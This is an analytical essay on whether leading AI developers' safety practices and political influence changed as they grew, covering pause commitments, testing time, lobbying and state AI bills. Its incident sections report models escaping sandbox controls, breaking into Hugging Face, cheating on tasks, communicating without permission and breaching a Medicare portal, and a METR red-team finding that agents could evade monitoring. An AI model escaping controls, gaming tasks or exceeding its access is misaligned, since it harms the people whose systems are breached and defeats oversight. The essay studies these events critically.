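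No accident or law came just before the team lost its access to chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to fire him and never returned to work. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, so internal politics may have made the shortage worse without causing it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they changed course to put more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theories about future ones. That could be a reasonable way to do safety work, but it does not explain why OpenAI failed to supply the compute it had promised.

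Departures from the team also reduced the number of people working on long-term risks. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so 30 people would have been about 4% of its staff. By August 2024 it had well over 1,000, so 16 would have been less than 2%. These figures leave out people who worked on security or everyday misuse, whose numbers may have grown.

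Nobody has published a reliable series for the years since then. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) estimated very roughly that the people focused on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, the last shortly before a serious incident in July 2026. Dissolving a team doesn't always end its work. Microsoft, for example, kept its compulsory security checks after it closed its Trustworthy Computing group. But people scattered among product teams may find it harder to object to a product than a central team would.

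OpenAI also changed its mission statement six times in nine years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), and removed the reference to safety as it restructured into a more conventional company. This is poor evidence about its practice, since the Superalignment team did not get its chips even when the statement still mentioned safety.

### How four developers weakened their pause commitments

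Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It rewrote the policy in October 2024 with more flexible thresholds but kept the promise to pause.

Anthropic's safety policy affected how it released Claude Opus 4, but the company complied partly by narrowing what the policy required. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to the model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. About a week before the release, however, it had changed the security standard the model had to meet to exclude theft by some kinds of insider.

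In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. The new version was stricter in other ways, and the reviewers gave Anthropic credit for promising outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures and outside reviews of its risk reports.

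Just before this change, Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $380bn, and its revenue had grown roughly tenfold in a year. In the same month as the change, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract over it. So although the timing of the change could be evidence that growth made Anthropic less careful, the company was probably not willing to give up every promise for money. By keeping the pause commitment, it might have lost its place among the leading developers, not just one customer.

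OpenAI had introduced its own exception in April 2025, which allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Three months earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at reasoning. OpenAI wrote the exception after its lead had shrunk, though it did not name DeepSeek as the reason.

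A sensible argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model with the same abilities adds less risk than the first did. A careful developer that withdraws may also only leave the market to careless ones. The argument is weaker when every leading developer has a similar clause. Once one of them releases a model without safeguards, the clauses let all the others follow, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Each developer also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and has an interest in judging leniently.

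The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in mid-2026 that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. All four companies still had conditions for halting development in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In its policy at the time, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce. xAI's policy had no such condition.

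These two findings don't prove that all four companies changed their policies within six months. OpenAI's policy already had its exception when METR counted it as having a halting condition. METR asked whether a condition existed, while the institute's reviewers asked how firm it was, so they may have read some of the same text differently. Anthropic's change is the clearest, because METR described the version that Anthropic replaced in February.

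Growth is a poor explanation for why all four companies loosened the same kind of promise, since Google and Meta were already among the largest companies in the world while Anthropic was growing tenfold a year. A change in founders' control does not explain it either, because Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta throughout. Competition is more plausible because it affected all four at once, and some of them mentioned it in their new conditions.

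In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause too. Each wanted other well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a pause with rivals. Former researchers had just issued widely read warnings, and some employees had resigned.

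### Less time for testing

OpenAI gave some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before release, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had about six months. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. This may be true of tests that a computer can run and score, but one person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

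OpenAI had far more money and staff in 2025 than in 2022, when GPT-4 testing began, so it could have afforded longer tests. It also had closer rivals, since several companies had models close to o3, whereas GPT-4 had no equal when it was ready. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if growth alone determined how long OpenAI tested its models, the testing time should have increased.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed another problem with timing in 2026, when OpenAI told them that outsiders had finished testing a model only after many OpenAI employees had been using it for some time. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have been no better. The delay matters more than it once did because a model can now cause harm before release.

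### The July incident and OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to faults in the models: they tried to cheat on tasks they could not solve, rarely gave up, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

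OpenAI also found faults in its own procedures. It had not used the safeguards that protect its customers, and its monitoring did not cover these tests. It later calculated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. They fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume. OpenAI detected the wider intrusion on July 19, almost eight weeks after the first signs.

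This supports the view that complexity can cancel some of the benefits of growth. OpenAI had monitoring tools, security staff and people who had seen the problem, but it failed to connect them. A small company might have made the same mistake, but because it would have had fewer teams, the people who saw the first signs would more likely have handled the outage too.

The company responded quickly after that, announcing on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as its reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model that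 reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. On August 7, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be at that level, it extended monitoring to everything the model did with software tools. This earlier commitment therefore helped change practice, although the incident makes it hard to tell how much.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The 20% it promised in 2023 was instead a share of all the computing power it had secured. If the monitored activity accounts for a quarter of OpenAI's computing, monitoring uses 5% of the total. That would still be a large, continuing expense that a company with little money could not easily match.

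Some critics doubted the motives for the August pause or its value. Stopping training can free chips for customers, but the shortage of computing power that had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan by September can't explain the pause. Siddiqui links that shortage to heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI released after the pause. The commentator thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards and for publishing the details, but argued that such safeguards leave the main problem unsolved if the models will still get around their instructions whenever they can.

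Anthropic did not pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It cited a 186-page risk report from August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing fast, preparing to go public and competing for the same customers. The clearest difference was that OpenAI had just had a serious public incident. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic's safeguards may also have been better than OpenAI's.

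On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It still released Astra, with stronger safeguards, as its framework allows.

The second pause came less than three weeks later. On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training on a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. It helped OpenAI decide when to stop, because the company had written down what had to be true for training to be safe and could see that one of those conditions no longer held.

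Public pressure was growing at the same time. OpenAI announced the wider pause a few hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The company said it expected to pause again. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Later that month, it said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

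OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It had also built a central system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

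These are changes in practice, and OpenAI spent time and money on them, but they don't yet show that it will stay careful. The new rules are only a few months old, and Microsoft closed its separate security group after 12 years.

### Counting OpenAI's incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The number does not show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than other developers', because OpenAI had widened its monitoring and reviewed old records, and so was finding incidents it would once have missed. It had also changed what it counted as an incident. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had mostly treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend,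 as a subject for research papers, and had started to see new kinds of effect on the outside world only in 2026.

OpenAI made that statement after the press had revealed an incident, so its openness was partly a response to exposure. It told the public about its role in the Hugging Face break-in within a day of discovering it, but it was much slower in another case. An agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

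Outside tests suggest that OpenAI's monitoring had been weaker than its policies implied. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that agents could have avoided the system in several ways and that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI had written in August that it was already monitoring many of its most advanced runs before the July incident. The two accounts may refer to different systems or dates, but OpenAI's description implied better coverage. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

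### Outside evaluators and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave outsiders much more access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have access much like its employees', and compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators*. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, including METR. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

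Unlike bank supervisors, METR can't order a company to change what it does. It can only report what it finds, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. But the studies of American banks suggest that close attention from supervisors improves banks' behaviour even when it leads to few formal warnings, so METR's access could still be useful.

The access soon produced information that Anthropic's own documents lacked. On November 5, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report, which the company had used to argue that it did not need to pause, had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that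 it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based that judgement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

METR's finding shows that a long and detailed report can be wrong on an important point, and that Anthropic let METR find the mistake and make it public. It does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, because measuring how much AI speeds up research is difficult and the company was changing quickly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the conclusion.

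On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three deny this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers also warned that the messages about their dismissal had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

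Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company with real secrets has to enforce its rules, even against safety staff. OpenAI also expanded METR's formal access a month later, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to exclude METR altogether. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make staff more cautious about telling evaluators anything the company hasn't approved. The July incident got worse because early warnings didn't reach the right people, so anything that discourages open disagreement is itself a safety problem.

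OpenAI has responded to pressure before by changing how it treats critics. Until May 2024, under its exit agreements, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. According to Kahn, Altman promised to change the agreements after the news site Vox revealed the terms, and said he had not known about the provision. Publicity appears to have brought about the change within days, after employees had failed to get it privately.

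### Grades since December 2025

The Future of Life Institute also graded developers in December 2025, so its index gives a rough measure of change over six months. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai each dropped at least one grade.

Some of these changes may be very small. A C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28, so a few hundredths of a point could account for its lower grade. Meta's 1.32 was similarly close to a grade boundary. But xAI's score fell by at least 0.35, because a D starts at 1.0 and it scored 0.65.

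The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. It also brought in one new reviewer. Either change could have moved a company's grade even if the company did nothing differently. The reviewers finished in June, so their grades don't reflect the Hugging Face incident or any of OpenAI's later measures.

xAI's owner became far larger in February 2026 through the merger with SpaceX, yet its safety grade fell. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, which explains part of the drop. The reviewers also criticised it for reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including minors. The merger gave xAI access to more money, but there is no sign that it spent much of it on safety in the following months.

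Meta published a more detailed framework that now covers the risk of losing control of a model. The reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after it reorganised its AI leadership. The reorganisation explains this better than growth does, since Meta had been very large for years without showing much interest in such risks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, but weakened its commitment to pause, so the framework covers more risks but binds the company less firmly.

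Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim has some support from the drug industry, where companies improved their transparency scores after several years of outside rating.

### Laws, lawsuits and more capable models

Laws came just before several improvements in what developers disclose. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers released models and, for some risks, models that only OpenAI's staff use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached. OpenAI said its main safety framework already went beyond the law in some respects, so the new document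 may have changed what outsiders could read more than what OpenAI's staff did.

Lawsuits can speed up product changes. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in his death. The company promised parental controls the same day and introduced them about a month later. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so the number of people at risk had not been enough to make OpenAI add the controls before the lawsuit.

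A legal agreement also required OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to appoint another director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had made the agreement with California's attorney general to get approval for its restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI chose Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had to appoint someone by October anyway, but the incident may explain why it chose someone with Christiano's background.

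California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident. On October 14 the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the same day eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to users. These cases are too recent to have had much effect. But because of them, OpenAI was under unusually heavy scrutiny when it adopted its latest safeguards, so it is too early to conclude that it would have adopted them without that scrutiny.

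Competition can also make a developer more careful. OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors a month after Anthropic gave METR wide access. OpenAI may already have been planning them, but neither company wants customers and regulators to think it has more to hide than the other. Competition seems to make developers more careful where outsiders can easily compare what they do, and less careful where taking care would delay a model's release.

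Models' growing abilities also caused some of the tightening. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 OpenAI began to plan as though each new model might pose a "high" risk. OpenAI's later rules for Astra also depended on what the model could do. But more capable models need more care, so a developer can take more precautions every year while the danger still increases.

Suppose a developer's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions in one year, and its monitoring stops 90% of them, so 10 get through. The next year its agents do far more work and attempt 1,000 dangerous actions. The developer has improved its monitoring, which now stops 97%, but 30 get through. The public faces three times as many failures even though the developer is making more effort to prevent them. Each failure may also be worse, because a more capable agent can do more damage before anybody stops it.

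Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in July. The company had tested the barriers around its models and believed they worked, but the models were good enough to find flaws that nobody had known about, so barriers that may have held earlier models failed. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, Anthropic would have to speed up its safety work considerably just to keep the risk at the same level.

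## Whether growing AI developers are gaining influence over their rules

Several safety improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic came shortly after a new law or a lawsuit. If developers can weaken such laws as they grow, they may lose one of their main reasons to be careful. Both companies spend far more on politics than they did in 2023. This shows that they want influence, but they may not be getting it, and influence isn't always bad for the public.

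### How to tell influence from capture

A developer has influenced a rule if the rule would have been different without the developer. It has captured the rule only if the difference benefits the developer at the public's expense. If a company points out that a badly drafted clause would ban harmless research, and legislators fix the clause, the company has influenced the law and probably improved it.

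A developer's support for a rule is stronger evidence of public spirit if the rule would make the developer do something new. A developer that already publishes its safety tests gives up little by supporting a law that makes everyone publish them, so its support is weak evidence. The law may still be worth having, because it stops the developer from deciding later to keep its tests private.

How safety rules are enforced matters as much as what they require. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had no penalties for breaking it, and its members' pollution did not fall faster than other firms'. A developer that asks for strict duties but resists fines and independent inspectors may want similarly unenforced rules.

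It also helps to compare how much a rule would burden its proposer and the proposer's rivals. If it would burden the rivals much more, the proposer has a selfish reason to support it.

Whether a developer changed the final text of a bill is the hardest thing to judge, because legislators may have other reasons to drop the clauses it opposed. The sponsor may want to win votes, or other groups may ask for the same cuts. Suppose a developer objects to 10 clauses and legislators drop eight of them. If they also drop 16 of the 20 clauses the developer never mentioned, its objections probably made no difference, because legislators dropped 80% of each set.

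These tests apply only to written rules. If a developer persuades a senator not to write a bill, there is no text to compare. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what politicians discuss.

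### Why large firms sometimes want strict rules

In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the FDA power over tobacco. Smaller companies such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) presents a model in which such support is normal. A rule raises every firm's costs, but it may also force the weakest firms to close, and the survivors then gain their customers.

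Suppose a testing rule costs every AI developer $10m a year. A start-up with $50m in revenue can't afford this and closes. If a large developer picks up $30m of the start-up's sales and keeps half as profit, it gains $15m, which is $5m more than the rule costs it. It would support the rule even if the tests prevented no harm. The large developer benefits in this way only when the cost is mostly fixed. If the rule cost a certain amount per user instead, the large developer would pay far more than the start-up and would probably oppose it.

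To test the model, Macedoni and Weinberger used more than 20,000 US lobbying reports that mention regulatory costs. They classified some by hand as supporting or opposing stricter rules, then trained a program that classified the rest with 86–87% accuracy. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than a firm at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The difference was largest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed.

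This second result is good evidence for the selfish explanation, since a firm that cared about the public would have no obvious reason to care more in a concentrated industry. The researchers also checked whether large firms support rules in order to shape them, to advertise their quality or to improve their reputation, and none of these motives explained the pattern. But they compared different firms, so they can't tell whether a firm starts to favour strict rules as it grows. Many lobbying reports also don't state a position, and the firms that do state one may be unusual.

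A rule can do good even if companies support it for selfish reasons. The Texas bond requirement for oil producers drove out many of the large firms' smaller rivals, but it also reduced pollution. A large AI developer's support for compulsory testing could equally come from concern about safety or from a wish to drive out smaller rivals. Its motive would be clearer if it kept supporting the rule after legislators exempted small developers, because it would then have to pay for testing without driving any start-ups out. The new laws in California and New York put their main duties only on large developers.

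### Lobbying and campaign spending

Companies that lobby the US government have to report their spending every quarter.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.2m | $0.3m | $19m |
| 2024 | $0.7m | $1.8m | $24m |
| 2025 | $3.1m | $3.0m | $26m |
| First half of 2026 | $3.5m | $2.2m | $13m |

Anthropic spent $210,000 in its first year of lobbying, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its spending had risen about fifteenfold by 2025, and OpenAI's rose more than tenfold over the same two years. Lobbying spending by established companies has changed much less. Google spent roughly $6.5m and Microsoft roughly $5m in the first half of 2026, about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

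The AI developers' revenue grew at least as fast as their lobbying spending. OpenAI's revenue rose about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, in line with its lobbying spending, while Anthropic's revenue rose about ninetyfold. OpenAI spent about 0.015% of its annualized revenue on lobbying in 2025, close to Meta's 0.013%. Lobbying costs companies of this size so little relative to their revenue that their spending on it is a poor measure of their influence.

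The exact totals also depend on how spending is counted, though both methods show fast growth. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at $7.5m for the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1m for the second quarter, but the company figures in Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, add up to $4.4m. The higher total may include separate reports by outside lobbying firms.

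Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but usually not what it wanted. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic disclosed $1.56m of spending on subjects that included AI legislation, export controls and military purchasing. It added three lobbyists who had worked for Congress, the White House or the Defense Department, one of whom had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Six large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. This lobbying is good evidence that the companies have access to officials, but officials can still refuse their requests.

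The US government sometimes acts against the interests of AI developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led it to take its models offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The government also delayed the release of an OpenAI model. Both companies set records for lobbying spending that quarter, so some of the rise was probably a response to trouble with the government. Banks with weak finances may lobby more for the same reason.

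The link between lobbying and policy is clearer in Nvidia's case. The company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9m in 2025, and its chief executive met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed a ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China that July and lifted it in December, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia very likely influenced the decision, though Trump was also negotiating with China over trade and might have offered the chips as a concession anyway.

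Developers and their owners spend much more on elections than on lobbying. Anthropic gave $20m in February 2026 to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). It gave another $20m in July, bringing the total to more than 11 times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125m in 2026 on candidates who favour lighter regulation. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman's personal donations are not OpenAI's, but voters and politicians may see little difference. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180m in donations from AI developers, their leaders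 and investors to groups like Public First and Leading the Future before the 2026 elections.

Political donors in the AI industry don't all support the same side. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in 2026. Groups linked to Anthropic put $10m into supporting him, according to Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, while Leading the Future campaigned against him, and he lost the primary. Stigler's theory of regulation treats an industry as having a common interest, which fits AI poorly on this question. Still, rich donors on both sides can be far from what the public wants.

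Federal totals leave out spending in the states. In a January 2026 California filing, OpenAI listed itself as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). New York's legislature had passed its AI safety bill the month before, but the governor had not yet signed it.

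### Signs of influence in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles instead of spending records. They listed 27 patterns of corporate influence, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, sponsoring research and exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers read each article and noted which patterns it described. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common patterns were ignoring existing laws and interpreting them in doubtful ways.

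These numbers depend heavily on which articles the team read. Of these, 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared articles about regulation and influence, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The patterns were also hard to identify consistently. Before discussing their differences, the two readers chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

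The list is also much broader than capture in the usual sense. It includes copyright infringement, for example, which breaks the law but doesn't necessarily give a company power over the people who enforce it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these activities changed any rules. Articles from early 2025 contained about three patterns on average, up from two in earlier periods, but this may be because companies became more active or because reporters paid more attention. The study is most useful as a checklist for investigating a particular rule.

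### Three state bills

Legislators weakened all three of the best-known state bills on AI safety before they reached their final form.

| Bill | Earlier version | Later version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | The state could sue before any harm occurred, and a new office would oversee developers | Penalties mainly after harm or when danger was imminent, and no new office | Vetoed in September 2024 |
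| California SB 53 | Independent audits from 2030 | No compulsory audits | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Fines of up to $10m, then $30m for repeat violations, and a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m, and no such ban | Signed in December 2025 |

Anthropic's influence is clearest in SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked for both of the changes in the table, among others. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted many of them, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amended bill would still have required independent audits, and it would have applied to Anthropic as well as its rivals.

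But the change may have had a downside for the public. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should punish bad results instead of prescribing methods. This is reasonable for moderate harms but works much less well for a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage. Whether the change amounts to regulatory capture depends on how likely officials were to make good use of the power to sue early.

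OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as these companies wanted, but start-ups, investors, some academics and several of California's members of Congress had also opposed it. Newsom said he objected because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might also be dangerous. That reason suggests he wasn't acting only for the largest developers, though it may not have been his real one. Elon Musk supported the bill, but his company xAI later got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a developer's position on a law is a poor guide to its own practices.

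Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, so it gave up little by supporting it. OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had agreed to federal testing or signed the EU's code of practice. The final law has a much narrower version, which lets a suitable federal rule replace the state's incident-reporting requirements. Technology companies had often fought compulsory audits, but it is unclear whether they got the audit requirement removed from this bill.

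The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them change those frameworks if they explain why. It had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

The RAISE Act moved furthest towards what the industry wanted. Anthropic took no formal position on the bill the legislature passed, though its co-founder Jack Clark had criticised it as too broad. Investors and industry groups campaigned against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

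There are at least two other explanations for Hochul's changes. Having the same rules in two large states makes compliance easier without necessarily making anyone less safe, and Trump had just issued an executive order against state AI laws, so she may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the federal government. Removing the ban on releasing dangerous models was a bigger change than lowering the fines. At its annualized revenue for the end of 2025, OpenAI took in $1m in less than half an hour and $10m in under five hours, so neither fine would have worried it much. The episode is fairly good evidence that the industry as a whole had influence, but it doesn't show that any one developer gained influence by growing.

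### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have all opposed state regulation of AI, arguing that differing state laws make compliance difficult. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking such laws for several years, which is evidence against the idea that the industry controls Congress. Anthropic had also opposed such a ban, according to Legis1.

Anthropic drafted a federal AI safety bill that would override some state laws. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it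 showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The draft would add some outside checks, but without a licensing system a developer might be able to choose a lenient evaluator. Chemical companies in Responsible Care and Facebook's privacy assessors show that outside review can achieve little when it isn't demanding. The requirement for imminent danger would also make it hard to stop a model whose risks were serious but uncertain. If the government had to prove its case in court, it would need detailed evidence, and the developer would hold most of it.

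When Anthropic was a much smaller company, it also wanted SB 1047 to limit government action before harm occurred, so its growth is a poor explanation for that part of the draft. It also did not necessarily contradict itself on state laws, because a company can oppose banning them when no federal rules would replace them and still support a national standard. The important question is whether the national standard would be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

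Other critics have accused Anthropic of using safety to get rid of competitors. Earle quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis, who said a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". This criticism and the safety advocates' complaint could both be true, because a law could require paperwork that start-ups can't afford and still do little to stop a large developer from releasing a dangerous model.

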